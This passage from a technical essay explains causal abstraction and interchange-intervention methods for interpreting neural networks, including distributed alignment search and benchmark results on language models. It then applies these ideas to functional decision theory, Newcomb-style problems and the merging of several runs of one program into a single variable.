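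A swap can create a combination of values that no input produces, even though each copied value comes from a real run. For example, if we treat the program text T as the input to the two-run model, copying A from a run with T=0 into a run with T=1 leaves P and A with different values.

In language models, such combinations can have larger effects than any real change of input. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) used pairs of movie reviews that differ in an adjective and a verb. In Pythia-410m, copying the internal states at just those two words in one of the later layers moved the output 22% further than replacing the whole review did.

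### Variables that lie along a direction

In the hierarchical equality network, each variable has its own neurons. Trained networks often spread a variable over neurons that also carry other variables. Geiger and colleagues give an example in which the output should be 1 if two input bits, X1 and X2, are both 1. Two neurons store the bits in coordinates tilted by 20 degrees:

- N1 = 0.94 X1 + 0.34 X2
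- N2 = −0.34 X1 + 0.94 X2

The output neuron undoes the tilt, adds up the two bits and checks whether the total is 2.

Suppose the base is X1=0, X2=1 and the source is X1=1, X2=0. Taking X1 from the source should make both bits 1, so the output should be 1. But copying N1 alone gives a total of about 1.77 and an output of 0. Copying both neurons gives the source's output, which is also 0.

A distributed interchange intervention copies only the part of the state that lies along a chosen direction. If h is the list of neuron values and d is a direction of length 1, the new state is

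h_base + d (d · (h_source − h_base)).

The direction d for X1 is (0.94, −0.34). The base state is (0.34, 0.94) and the source state is (0.94, −0.34), so the formula gives (1.28, 0.60). The network reaches this same state when both bits are 1, and its output is 1. The part of the state perpendicular to d still depends on the base input, so this is an interventional rather than a hard intervention. If a variable needs more than one dimension, the intervention copies along several perpendicular directions.

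Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the directions by training. The researcher picks a layer and how many directions to use, and starts with random ones. For many pairs of base and source inputs, she works out what the algorithm would output after the swap and performs the distributed swap in the network. She then adjusts the directions, but not the network's weights, to make the network more likely to produce the algorithm's output, and tests the directions on new pairs. Geiger and colleagues report that this works for a network that was trained on hierarchical equality and has no visible trace of the algorithm in its weights. DAS found a rotation of the hidden neurons that makes the algorithm a constructive abstraction of the rotated network. Restricting the search to rotations matters because a map of unlimited complexity could fit many unrelated algorithms.

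Tanyel and Ayvaz show that even a single learned direction can mislead, using a state of two numbers whose sum is the output. Replacing the base with the source raises the first number by 1 and leaves the second alone, so copying the whole state raises the output by 1. An intervention could instead copy only along the direction halfway between (1, 0), the change in the state, and (1, 1), the direction in which the output rises fastest. This adds 0.85 to the first number and 0.35 to the second, so the output rises by about 1.21, partly because of a change in the second number that the source input never causes.

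DAS favours such directions because its usual training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz used the movie reviews to train a direction in the last internal state of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. Copying the value along this direction from another review moved the output three times as far as replacing the whole review. Across fourteen models, training the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole input brought its effect much closer to that target. A large effect found with DAS is therefore not enough to show that the network uses the direction that strongly.

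### Interchange intervention accuracy

Trained networks rarely agree with an algorithm on every swap. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps after which the two give the same output. If the base and source are always the same input, it is the proportion of inputs on which the network and the algorithm agree. This measure counts each output as right or wrong, whereas other error measures record how far apart the two models are.

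The score depends on which swaps it includes. In the hierarchical equality task, Y1 is True for a third of the inputs, so the base and source have different values of Y1 in 2,916 of the 6,561 pairs. In the remaining 3,645, the swap should not change the answer, so a cell that the network never uses would score 56%.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, measured how much the choice of swaps matters in a network that recognises handwritten digits. He built reduced versions of the network that kept 64, 128 or 256 of the 512 neurons in its second hidden layer. Each test took two images and swapped each kept neuron with a fixed probability, in both the original and the reduced network. The best reduced network kept 256 neurons. With a swap probability of 0.5, which swapped about 128 neurons in an average test, it agreed with the original in 69% of tests. With a probability of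 0.1, which swapped about 26, it agreed in 99%.

Asiaee also computed confidence bounds for these scores that remain valid when researchers check their results as they go and stop when the score looks good, as they often do. A simpler 95% bound on the error, √(ln 40 / 2n), or about 4 percentage points for 1,000 tests, is valid only if the number of tests n is fixed in advance. With the milder swaps, 64 tests were enough to establish that the best reduced network had an accuracy of at least 90%. With the harsher ones, none of the reduced networks reached that standard. He notes that such a bound does not show whether the simpler model captures the causal structure of interest.

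### Recent results on language models

Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without errors. They used DAS to look for the separate numbers, the sums of two numbers and the total in each layer. In the first four layers, they could locate each of the three numbers with high accuracy. By layer 11, they could find only the total. In the layers between, they could not locate any separate number or partial sum with full accuracy. They located the sum of the first two numbers more accurately than the other partial sums, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to the third number when it processes the second.

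They ask whether an accuracy of, say, 70% would mean that the algorithm is mostly right or that it is a completely misleading description. To address this, they let different algorithms describe different inputs. They assign any input that none of these algorithms fits to a trivial model, which computes the answer in one step and is always accurate but explains nothing. The strength of a combined hypothesis is the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model.

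On a second task, with 64 logical expressions, one combination of two algorithms covered 88% of the inputs with perfect accuracy, while neither algorithm alone covered half of them. When Pîslar and colleagues required only 80% accuracy, each single algorithm covered every input. Their method assigns inputs to algorithms according to which swaps succeeded, so these figures show that a large set of well-described inputs exists, but they don't provide a rule explaining why the network would treat those inputs differently.

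Mueller and colleagues compare methods on a common set of tasks, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. For multiple-choice questions, their algorithm finds the position of the right answer and then retrieves the letter at that position. To separate these two variables, they use source questions with a different correct position and different letters. Suppose the base question offers A, B, C and D, while the source offers W, X, Y and Z and its second choice is correct. Copying the position should make the model answer B, while copying the letter should make it answer X.

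For two-digit addition, the researchers look for where the network represents the carried 1. If the base input is 17 + 25 and the source input is 30 + 47, which has no carry, copying the carry value from the source to the base should change the answer from 42 to 32. The researchers exclude all examples that the model gets wrong without an intervention.

The table gives the accuracy in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer's accuracy in brackets. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents a state as many features, few of which are active at once. For the middle two methods, training selects the neurons or features that best match the variable.

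| Variable and model | DAS | Selected neurons | Selected autoencoder features | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Answer position, school science questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| A city's continent, Llama 3.1 8B | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Carried 1, Llama 3.1 8B | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
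| Carried 1, Gemma 2 2B | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |

DAS usually does best, as expected, since it is the only one of these methods that uses the algorithm to construct its features. The methods clearly fail on the carried 1. Mueller and colleagues describe the results as no better than chance for Gemma and as faint signs of success for Llama. These models may add without carrying, or they may store the carry in a form that no set of straight directions can capture.

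Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that one team in a later competition on the same benchmark improved on these methods with non-linear maps. These gains are harder to interpret, because a more flexible map can itself perform more of the computation attributed to the network.

### Values stored in several places

A network may also store one value in several places. Suppose two neurons, R1 and R2, both store an input bit X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The base is X=1 and the source is X=0. Copying R1 from the source doesn't change the output, because R2 is still 1. Copying both neurons changes the output to 0. If the output were the average of the two neurons, copying one would have half the effect of copying both.

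Language models show similar patterns. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's movie reviews, copying the state at only the adjective or only the verb in an early layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B had about half the effect of copying the whole layer. Copying the whole layer has the same effect as replacing the input, because everything later depends on the input only through that layer. However, the adjective and the verb are separate pieces of evidence about the review rather than two copies of one value.

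Later layers can also undo an intervention by taking in the replaced information again. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) describes a model that has to match names with descriptions. The experiment swapped the names in the input, then copied in internal states from a run with the original names. Restoring the states at certain marker words before layer 13 had no effect, because the markers took in the swapped names again in layers 13 to 16.

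Information about a word can also spread to later words. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) changes one word in a story and then restores that word's original internal state at a later layer. If this recovers the original answer, either the information has not yet spread to later words or the model still reads it from the original position. Once the information has spread and the model no longer reads from that position, restoring that one state does not recover the answer.

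One remedy is to copy the value at every later stage as well. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) replaces the states in a chosen layer and all subsequent layers, so that later layers cannot suppress the change. These experiments show that a swap in one place can fail, or only partly succeed, because the rest of the network is still computing from the base input. None of them isolates a spare component that takes over when researchers patch another one.

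If R1 and R2 are in one cell, the merge map built from reached values covers only (0, 0) and (1, 1), which it maps to 0 and 1. Copying the whole cell from a single source always produces one of these pairs, so it is a joint setting. Copying only one neuron, or copying the two from different sources, can produce (0, 1) or (1, 0), which have no high-level value.

When the input is the program text, the same construction gives the partial merge map for F. Copying both return values from a run with T=0 into a run with T=1 then amounts to do(P=0, A=0). A successful swap of the whole cell shows what happens when all the copies change together, but not that anything in the system makes them change together.

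## Merging separate runs into one variable

We build F in two steps. The first reduces the voltages in each machine to a return value, P or A, and the second merges P and A into F. The composition of two exact transformations is also exact, so we can check each step separately.

Suppose the circuits ignore differences in voltage within each range, so the first step succeeds. Every setting of P and A on the allowed list then comes from some setting of the voltages, so F correctly summarises the voltages only if it correctly summarises P and A. We therefore only have to check the merge.

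But if an engineer may overwrite one register and leave the other alone, the allowed interventions for the first step include do(A=0), and the modeller cannot drop that intervention just before the merge.

### Four settings with four results

In every context of the two-run model, setting (P, A) to (1,1) gives a payoff of $1,000,000, (1,0) gives $1,001,000, (0,1) gives $0, and (0,0) gives $1,000. Because these four payoffs are all different, no two-valued F gives a strong abstraction.

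Suppose a merge map assigns 0 or 1 to each of the four pairs, and the high-level model keeps the box and the payoff as they are. At least two pairs must share a value, f. Setting P and A to either pair fixes F at f without fixing the box or the payoff, so both settings correspond to do(F=f). A strong abstraction has to reproduce the results of both, but do(F=f) has only one result in a given context, and the two pairs have different payoffs. So there is no strong abstraction, and no constructive one either, because every constructive abstraction is strong.

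The same proof rules out a variable with three values. It uses only settings of both runs at once, so it still holds if single-run settings are excluded. It would fail if the high-level model left out the payoff and contained only F and the box, because F could then be P, with A ignored. But that F describes the predictor's run, and a player could not use it to compare payoffs.

Sometimes a merge fails only because the modeller chose the wrong map. In a model from Xia and Bareinboim, the probability of heart disease is 0.9 if LDL is high and HDL is low, and 0.1 otherwise. Adding the two to get total cholesterol fails because it merges "high LDL, low HDL" with "low LDL, high HDL", which have different effects. Subtracting HDL from LDL works because it merges only "both low" with "both high", which have the same effect. In the two-run model, every merge fails because no two pairs have the same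 effect.

One can still treat the pair (P, A) as a single variable with four values, and this gives a constructive abstraction. Each setting of the pair has one result, and do(A=0) has no counterpart because it is compatible with two of the four values. But (1,0) is not an output of f. A player who used this variable would still have to decide which of its four values to compare, which F was supposed to determine.

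Another option is to average over the low-level settings that a value covers, as with the two cholesterol diets. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, do this for two cheap insurance plans, which lead to approved claims with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. At one company, four in five customers with a cheap plan have the better one, compared with one in five at the other company. If the average is weighted by these shares, "buy a cheap plan" gives an approval probability of 0.74 at the first company and 0.26 at the second.

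In Newcomb's problem, the choice of weights decides what the player should do. Let F equal A, so that do(F=1) covers the pairs (1,1) and (0,1), while do(F=0) covers (1,0) and (0,0). If the weights give P=1 the same probability q in both cases, do(F=1) has an expected payoff of 1,000,000q and do(F=0) has 1,000,000q + 1,000, so the player takes both boxes, as in causal decision theory. If the weights instead match how often each pair occurs without intervention, the mismatched pairs get weight 0, the expected payoffs are 1,000,000 and 1,000, and the player takes one box. Averaging therefore makes F well defined only after the weights are chosen, and that choice already settles whether the player should take one box or two.

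### Checking F against each definition

The four-outcome proof assumes that someone may set P and A to different values. Suppose instead that the only allowed interventions are the empty one and the two joint settings. Beckers and Halpern require a total map, so F needs a value even when the runs disagree. Let F equal A again. (Letting F equal P gives the same verdicts.) The high-level model is:

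- F = T
- B = F
- U = 1,000,000 B + 1,000 (1 − F)

The intervention map ω leaves the empty intervention as it is, and translates do(P=1, A=1) into do(F=1) and do(P=0, A=0) into do(F=0).

**Exact transformation.** If both machines always work, the models agree in all six cases (three interventions in each of two contexts). Joint settings do not fix the box or the payoff, so a high-level model with the wrong payoff for F=0 would fail this comparison.

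The transformation is no longer exact if an exogenous fault has a positive probability of making the player's machine return the opposite of T. If T=1 and the fault occurs, A is 0 but the box is full, so the high-level state has F=0 and a full box. Setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing, so do(F=0) would have to leave this box full. But do(P=0, A=0) always leaves the box empty, and no high-level equations can satisfy both requirements. If the fault is possible but has probability 0, it does not affect the distributions, and the transformation is still exact.

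A modeller who picks ω by hand can hide the fault by translating do(P=0, A=0) into do(F=0, B=0), and do(P=1, A=1) into do(F=1, B=1). The high-level model then no longer has to predict the effect of F on the box correctly. But its list of interventions contains none that sets F alone, which is the intervention the functional player wants.

Under **uniform transformation**, the two routes have to agree for every distribution over contexts, including one that makes the fault certain. F therefore passes exactly when the runs agree in every context, however unlikely.

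Under τ-abstraction, the derived ω translates the joint settings into do(F=1) and do(F=0), as required, and rules out the trick with do(F=0, B=0). The state map reaches every combination of F, B and U, and the contexts T=0 and T=1 correspond to those of the high-level model. So F passes if the runs agree in every context. It fails if they disagree in any, because every τ-abstraction is a uniform transformation.

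Under **strong abstraction**, F fails even if the machines never malfunction, because interventions that set only one run now count. The intervention do(A=0) fixes F at 0, so it has the same high-level counterpart as do(P=0, A=0). But with T=1, the payoff is 1,001,000 after do(A=0) and 1,000 after do(P=0, A=0). The intervention do(P=0) causes a separate failure. It does not fix F, so it counts as the empty intervention, which must change nothing, but with T=1 it empties the box.

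| Definition | Runs agree in every context | Runs disagree only in contexts of probability 0 | Runs disagree with positive probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact transformation | holds | holds | fails |
| Uniform transformation | holds | fails | fails |
| τ-abstraction | holds | fails | fails |
| Strong or constructive abstraction | fails | fails | fails |

Even where F gives a τ-abstraction, someone could misuse it. Jørgensen and colleagues show that a τ-abstraction can turn a model that correctly predicts the effects of interventions into one that does not. For example, suppose T=1 and a technician overwrites only the player's output with 0. An observer who records only F, the box and the payoff would think the technician had set F to 0. The high-level model predicts a payoff of 1,000, but the observer sees 1,001,000, as the two-run model predicts. To tell that this was not an allowed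 intervention, the observer would have to know which machines the technician touched, which F does not record.

### A merge map for matching runs only

Any value for F is arbitrary when the runs disagree. Geiger and colleagues allow partial merge maps, so F can be 1 for the pair (1,1), 0 for (0,0), and undefined for (0,1) and (1,0). Whether this F passes depends on how one treats the undefined states.

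Undefined states can make it harder to find an intervention's high-level counterpart. The empty intervention allows all four pairs, and F has no value for two of them. The intervention do(A=0) allows (0,0), where F is 0, and (1,0), where F has no value.

A footnote in an earlier version of the paper by Geiger and colleagues covers this situation. If τ is undefined on any state in a set, the claim that τ maps that set onto another counts as false. Under this rule, neither the empty intervention nor do(A=0) has a counterpart, so the definition does not test them. It tests only interventions that set both runs to the same value, and F gives the right result for all of these. But two machines running unrelated programs would also pass, because the definition doesn't check what they return without an intervention. Applied literally, the rule also prevents ω from being surjective, since no low-level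 intervention corresponds to not intervening on F.

Alternatively, one could skip the undefined states when looking for an intervention's counterpart. The empty low-level intervention then corresponds to the empty high-level one, and do(A=0) corresponds to do(F=0). F fails because, with T=1, do(A=0) results in the pair (1,0), for which F has no value, while do(F=0) results in F=0.

In the published version, where only settings of whole cells have counterparts, do(A=0) has none, and the empty intervention counts as itself.

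| Rule for finding counterparts | Empty intervention | do(A=0) | Result if both machines always work | Result if they disagree in some context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One undefined state rules out a counterpart | not tested | not tested | joint settings agree, but ω is not surjective | the same; the disagreement goes unnoticed |
| Skip undefined states | tested | counts as do(F=0) | fails | fails |
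| Whole cells only | tested | not tested | passes | fails |

With whole cells only, F is a constructive abstraction in Geiger and colleagues' sense, and do(F=1) and do(F=0) have the effects functional decision theory ascribes to them. This is the best result possible for F in the two-run model. However, the high-level model doesn't predict what happens if someone changes only one machine.

### Three runs and a majority vote

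In some systems, F can pass even when settings of a single run count. Suppose three computers run f on the same problem and send their return values R1, R2 and R3 to a controller, which opens a valve if at least two are 1. Without interference, all three computers return T. Let F be the majority value of R1, R2 and R3. The high-level model has two equations: F = T, and the valve is open if F = 1.

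Each run can be left alone, set to 0 or set to 1, which makes 27 possible interventions on the runs.

| Intervention on the runs | How many | Values of F it allows | Counterpart | What happens to F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 and 1 | empty | equals T |
| set one run | 6 | 0 and 1 | empty | equals T, because the other two runs outvote it |
| set two runs to different values | 6 | 0 and 1 | empty | equals T, because the remaining run decides |
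| set two runs to the same value r | 6 | r | do(F=r) | equals r |
| set all three runs | 8 | their majority m | do(F=m) | equals m |

The two routes agree in every row and in both contexts because the valve's position depends only on F. They still agree when the valve is also set. Every high-level intervention also has a source, so the model is a strong abstraction of the three-run system. The abstraction is also constructive, because F and the valve have separate cells.

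Setting a single run doesn't break the abstraction here, because it counts as the empty intervention and meets the requirement that such an intervention change nothing in the high-level model. Beckers and Halpern's energy example failed this requirement, and the majority vote would too if one computer could malfunction. If the return values are 1, 1 and 0 in some context, F is 1, but setting R1 to 0 makes F 0. The strong abstraction therefore requires all three runs to agree in every context, even though the purpose of a majority vote is to handle disagreement. If only whole-cell settings count, F passes even with the malfunction.

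Two runs are enough if the controller opens the valve only when both return 1. Let F be 1 if both runs return 1, and 0 otherwise. Setting one run to 0 counts as do(F=0) and closes the valve. Setting one run to 1 counts as the empty intervention, and it changes nothing as long as the runs would otherwise agree. In Newcomb's problem, F fails because the box depends on one run and the rest of the payoff depends on the other, not because of the number of runs.

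Strong abstraction limits how far causal and functional decision theory can disagree. Suppose that F has two values, equals the common output whenever all runs agree, and is the only thing the payoff depends on. If the abstraction is strong, setting one run to 1 either makes F equal 1 or leaves it unchanged, and the same holds for 0. A functional player sets F, while a causal player sets only her own run, so the causal player never prefers the opposite output from the functional player, though she may be indifferent, as when her computer will be outvoted. In Newcomb's problem, however, the two players do prefer opposite outputs. F therefore cannot meet the strong standard in the cases where functional decision theory gives distinctive advice, and the theory's supporters have to argue for a weaker standard.

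### The general condition

The valve depends on the three runs only through their majority. In general, let r be the list of return values, π the merge map, and W any variable outside the cell. A merge works for settings of the whole cell if the equation for every such W has the form

W = g(π(r), other variables).

Two lists of return values with the same merged value then have the same effects.

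Xia and Bareinboim call the general version the abstract invariance condition. If two low-level states correspond to the same high-level state, then in every context the equations for each cell must give the same high-level value in both. They prove that a matching high-level model exists exactly when the low-level model satisfies this condition, or has the same observational, interventional and counterfactual distributions as one that does. In the high-level model they construct, one finds a variable's value by picking any low-level values that fit the high-level ones, applying the low-level equations, and merging the results. With the majority vote, one can pick either (1,1,0) or (1,1,1) for F=1, because the valve opens either way. With F equal to A in the two-run model, F=0 fits both (1,0) and (0,0), and whether the box is full or empty depends on which one picks.

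Strong abstraction adds a requirement for settings that fix only some of the runs. If such a setting leaves every value of F possible, it must leave F unchanged in every context. A setting that allows only one value of F meets the requirement, because nothing outside the cell depends on how F got that value.

A medical example from Xia and Bareinboim satisfies the invariance condition but not this further requirement. Patients can take two doses of a drug a month apart, and the high-level model records only whether they took both. Recovery depends on the doses only through this variable, so the merge works for whole cells. But in their model, wealthy patients who take the first dose usually take the second too, so some patients who would have taken neither will take both if made to take the first. Making them take the first dose doesn't by itself determine the merged variable, so it counts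 as the empty intervention, but it still changes that variable.

Xia and Bareinboim also give a high-level model of the drug that matches all the observational data but mispredicts the effects of interventions. It predicts that 85% of patients would recover if everyone had to take both doses, when the true figure is 50%.

Suppose the map gives F a value only when the runs agree. It then never gives two pairs the same value, so it trivially satisfies the invariance condition. If only whole-cell settings count, this F therefore passes no matter what the runs affect, as long as they agree in every context.

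This result does not depend on the variables being outputs of an algorithm. Suppose that a lesion always causes both smoking and cancer, and that neither occurs without it. We can then define a variable that is 1 if a person smokes and has cancer, 0 if neither is true, and undefined otherwise. This variable passes the same test, and setting it to 0 means preventing both the smoking and the cancer. Causal abstraction permits both this variable and F, so it cannot be functional decision theory's reason for treating the two cases differently.

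### Wentworth's argument for one boundary around all instances

One possible reason comes from the meaning of "agent". Wentworth (2020), in *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory*, considers two instances of an agent that run the same source code and an outcome that depends on both. Under functional decision theory, each instance should choose as if it were choosing for both. Wentworth tries to reach a similar conclusion by asking when running code can accurately be described as an agent.

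When we call a program an agent, we replace its loops, function calls and arithmetic with a simple high-level description, such as "this variable takes the value that maximises the payoff". Wentworth counts an abstraction as valid if the low-level details of different components are independent once we know their high-level variables. For example, astronomers can treat distant stars as points because, once they know each star's mass, momentum and position, the motion of the plasma in one star carries almost no information about the plasma in another.

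If we draw a boundary around only one instance of the agent and describe it only by what it maximises, we leave out the structure of its calculation. The other instance has the same structure, so the omitted details carry information about something outside the boundary, which makes the abstraction invalid. Wentworth compares the instances to two organisms of the same species, where you can learn much about one's genome from the other's. Drawing the boundary around both instances and the source code solves the problem, because all the shared structure is then inside. The system inside must still maximise something, so the copies of an arbitrary script don't become an agent when we draw a boundary around them all.

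This standard differs from the ones based on interventions. A causal model can keep P and A as separate variables, because each has definite effects and a common cause explains why they match. Wentworth objects that a description of one instance omits information about the other. But his argument does not show that the box and the payoff depend on the runs only through F. A boundary around both instances is a reason to consider them together, but someone inside or outside it could still change one without changing the other.

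One of two gaps that Wentworth calls "glaring" is that the outcome depends only on what the instances return, so it is unclear why the agent should care whether their internal structures are correlated. His tentative answer, which he calls hand-wavy, is that the agent should not be able to know its own output in advance, since an agent that knew it could do the opposite. If the agent does not know what it will return, it can infer from the known match between the internal structures that the outputs will match too. Wentworth would also prefer not to rely on logical uncertainty (uncertainty about the results of calculations one has not carried out). He suspects that one could instead define an intervention as replacing the information about what the agent does with other information, but he has not worked this out.

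The other gap is that Wentworth's argument gives no reason to put agents inside one boundary when they compute the same function but their internal structures are unconnected, much as unrelated species can evolve similar traits. He defers to Abram Demski, who has argued that decision theory should deal with behaviour that is correlated for a reason, not with agents that merely happen to have the same code.

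When a reader objected that two distant stars might happen to be identical without spoiling anyone's calculations, Wentworth agreed, since two dice can show the same number without being dependent. The test is whether an astronomer can learn anything about one star's details from another's that the high-level variables don't already provide. He compares two routes from the details of one star to those of another. One is direct, and the other goes up to the first star's high-level variables, across to the second's, and back down to its details. The two routes would give different results if solar flares on different stars were systematically correlated.

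By this standard, a boundary around the smoker's decision alone would be invalid too, because it omits the lesion, which also carries information about cancer. Wentworth's requirement that a boundary's contents maximise something presumably rules out putting the decision and the tumour inside one boundary.

The tests based on interventions treat coincidence differently. Suppose the predictor runs an unrelated program g that happens to return the same value as f on this problem. The model then needs a separate exogenous variable for each program, and these variables have different values in some contexts. If the actual context has probability 1, F still gives an exact transformation under joint settings, because the programs agree in that context, but it does not give a uniform transformation, because they disagree in others. If both machines run f, a single exogenous variable determines both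 outputs, so they agree in every context.

A uniform transformation thus requires something close to Demski's agreement "for a reason", but only relative to the contexts in the model. If the modeller leaves out every context in which f and g differ, F passes for f and g too. If the modeller leaves those contexts out because both programs are fixed and each can return only one value on the given problem, the same reasoning rules out all but one value of f. The model then has a single context and can't represent the player's uncertainty about what f returns.

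## Runs that depend on inputs and on each other

In the examples so far, a fixed number of machines run f on the same input. But runs of one program can also have different inputs, start other runs, or never take place.

### A player who can see into the box

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a variant of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, which they credit to Gary Drescher. The predictor puts in the million if and only if it predicts that the player would take only one box after seeing the million. Suppose it predicts this by running f on the input "full". The player then looks at the box and runs f on what she sees.

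Two features of the program text now matter: T(full), which is what a working machine returns on the input "full", and T(empty), which is what it returns on "empty". The equations are:

- P = T(full)
- B = P
- A = T(full) if B=1, and T(empty) if B=0
- U = 1,000,000 B + 1,000 (1 − A)

| T(full) | T(empty) | P | Box | A | Payoff U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | full | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | full | 1 | 1,000,000 |
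| 0 | 1 | 0 | empty | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | empty | 0 | 1,000 |

In the third row, the program takes both boxes when the million is there and one box when it is missing. The two runs return different values although neither machine has a fault, so a variable F that merges P and A has no value in this context. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* mentions that Christopher Meacham bans such policies. Even with this ban, F can lack a value in the second row if someone can tamper with the box. If a thief empties it before the player looks, the player's run returns 0 although the predictor's run returned 1.

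Merging the runs also creates a causal loop. The box depends on the predictor's run, and the player's run depends on the box. If both runs become F, then F determines the box and the box helps to determine F:

- B = F
- F = T(full) if B=1, and T(empty) if B=0

For the programs in the first and last rows, these equations have one solution, the correct one. For the program in the second row, they have two, F=1 with a full box and F=0 with an empty one, although only the first can occur in the original model. For the program in the third row, they have none, because a full box makes F equal 0, which empties the box, and an empty box makes F equal 1, which fills it.

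*Characterising Decision Theories* finds the same loop in versions of the puzzle where the predictor forecasts what the player will actually do. A player who takes one box exactly when the million is missing falsifies every such forecast. No predictor can be right about her 99% of the time, whichever way the causal arrows point. To fix this, the paper lets the forecast depend on the player's decision rule, which assigns a response to each thing she might see, including a full box.

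### One variable for each input

The graph that Yudkowsky and Soares draw for transparent boxes has a separate variable for each input. F(full) is what f returns on "full", and F(empty) is what it returns on "empty". The high-level model is:

- F(full) = T(full)
- F(empty) = T(empty)
- B = F(full)
- U = 1,000,000 B + 1,000 (1 − F(full)) if B=1, and 1,000 (1 − F(empty)) if B=0

The loop is gone, because the box now depends on F(full) and nothing leads back from the box to F(full). The mismatch is gone too. A program with F(full)=0 and F(empty)=1 gives different answers to different questions.

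Setting F(full) to 1 yields 1,000,000 dollars. Setting it to 0 yields 1,000 dollars if the player would take both boxes on seeing an empty one, and 0 if she wouldn't. If the predictor is right 99% of the time and the player takes both boxes when the million is missing, the expected payoff is 990,010 dollars for setting 1 and 11,000 dollars for setting 0. A functional player who sees the million therefore takes only that box. Causal and evidential players also take the extra 1,000 dollars, because they treat the full box as a settled fact.

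The functional player uses what she sees only to decide which variable to set. When she supposes that F(full) is 0, the box in that scenario is almost certainly empty. She then never sees a full box or runs f on "full", so the run in which she is making the supposition does not occur in that scenario. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and have their player reason that her body only "(maybe)" implements the procedure she is running.

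They would prefer to let the player choose a whole policy, which sets both F(full) and F(empty). They say this matters in some problems with several agents, but not in the ones they discuss. Here every policy with F(full)=1 earns $1,000,000, whatever its response to an empty box.

Computing these two variables from physical runs is difficult because the player's run belongs with F(full) if the box is full and with F(empty) if it is empty, but a cell has to contain the same variables in every context. One solution is to give the player two slots, A(full) and A(empty), and to mark the one she doesn't use as "not in use". P and A(full) then form the cell for F(full), and A(empty) forms the cell for F(empty). When the box is full, F(empty) is also "not in use", because nobody runs f on "empty" and so there is no return value to compute it from.

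### Slots for runs that may not happen

A causal model has a fixed list of variables, so it cannot gain a new one when a machine starts another run, but it can include more variables than any one context needs. *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* (Ibeling and Icard, 2019) develops causal models with infinitely many variables. In one example, an unknown number of aircraft produce identical blips on a radar screen. The model can have a variable for the position of the 77th aircraft, with the value "undefined" if there are fewer than 77.

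They assign each variable in such a model a time, a natural number, and let its equation depend only on variables with earlier times. The model then has exactly one solution under every intervention, because one can compute the values in order of time.

Ibeling and Icard also define interventions on running programs, as Icard does in *From Programs to Causal Models*. To fix X at 5, one runs the program as if the memory cell for X held 5 and blocks its attempts to write anything else there. A program might react to the intervention itself, even if X would have been 5 anyway. Ibeling and Icard exclude such programs, along with those whose variables have no suitable order in time, and prove that the remaining ones support the same "what if" claims as systems of computable equations.

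Geiger and colleagues use infinitely many slots to model bubble sort, an algorithm that sorts a list. It compares the first two entries and swaps them if the left one is larger, then does the same with the second and third, and so on to the end of the list. It repeats this process until a full pass makes no swaps. The length of the list and the number of passes have no upper limit, so the model has a slot for every position after every pass, as well as variables for the comparisons. A list of three numbers uses three positions, and the rest have the value "not in use".

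| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 and beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 2 | 1 | not in use |
| After pass 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | not in use |
| After pass 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | not in use |
| After every later pass | 1 | 2 | 3 | not in use |
| Merged value | 1 | 2 | 3 | not in use |

After a pass, each position except the last one in use holds the smaller of two numbers: the next entry in the old list, and the largest entry up to that point. The last position in use holds the largest number of all. (The equations printed in the paper contain slips, and would drop the last entry at every pass.)

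Geiger and colleagues simplify this model in three steps. They drop the comparisons, merge the values each position takes after the input into one infinite sequence per position, and replace each sequence with the number it settles on. The sequence for position 1 is 2, 1, 1, 1 and so on, so it is replaced with 1. The final model takes an unsorted list and returns a sorted one.

The merged model has causal loops although the original has none. In the original, the value at position 1 after the second pass depends on the value at position 2 after the first, and the value at position 2 after the second pass depends on the value at position 1 after the first. Once all the passes are merged, each position affects the other. A sorted list satisfies the resulting equations, which describe a state that another pass would leave unchanged.

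Rubenstein and colleagues prove a similar result for linear systems that settle to fixed values. Suppose that at each step the new X is half the old Y plus 1, and the new Y is half the old X plus 1. Both settle at 2. The high-level model has the equations X = ½Y + 1 and Y = ½X + 1, which form a loop and have the same solution. If someone holds X at 4 forever, Y settles at 3, as the high-level model predicts for do(X=4). But if she sets X to 4 at only one step, both return to 2. The theorem therefore allows only interventions that hold a variable at the same value at every step. Such an intervention is a joint setting, with time steps in place of runs.

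The bubble sort example is more restrictive. Geiger and colleagues define an intervention as a change to finitely many variables, which rules out setting a merged position, because that would change a variable in each of infinitely many passes. Their cyclic model therefore predicts the effect of changing the input list, but not the effect of holding position 1 at 7.

In the transparent-box problem, the predictor fills the box only once, so the loop doesn't come from a process that settles over time. Even if the predictor kept refilling the box to match the player's last response, the program in the third row would alternate between responses forever, and the one in the second row would keep giving its first response.

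Slots work for runs of f as they do for list entries. Each slot holds 0, 1 or "not in use". F equals a if at least one slot is in use and every slot in use holds a. If two slots in use hold different values, F has no value, as before. If no slot is in use, F is "not in use" too.

### When one run decides whether another takes place

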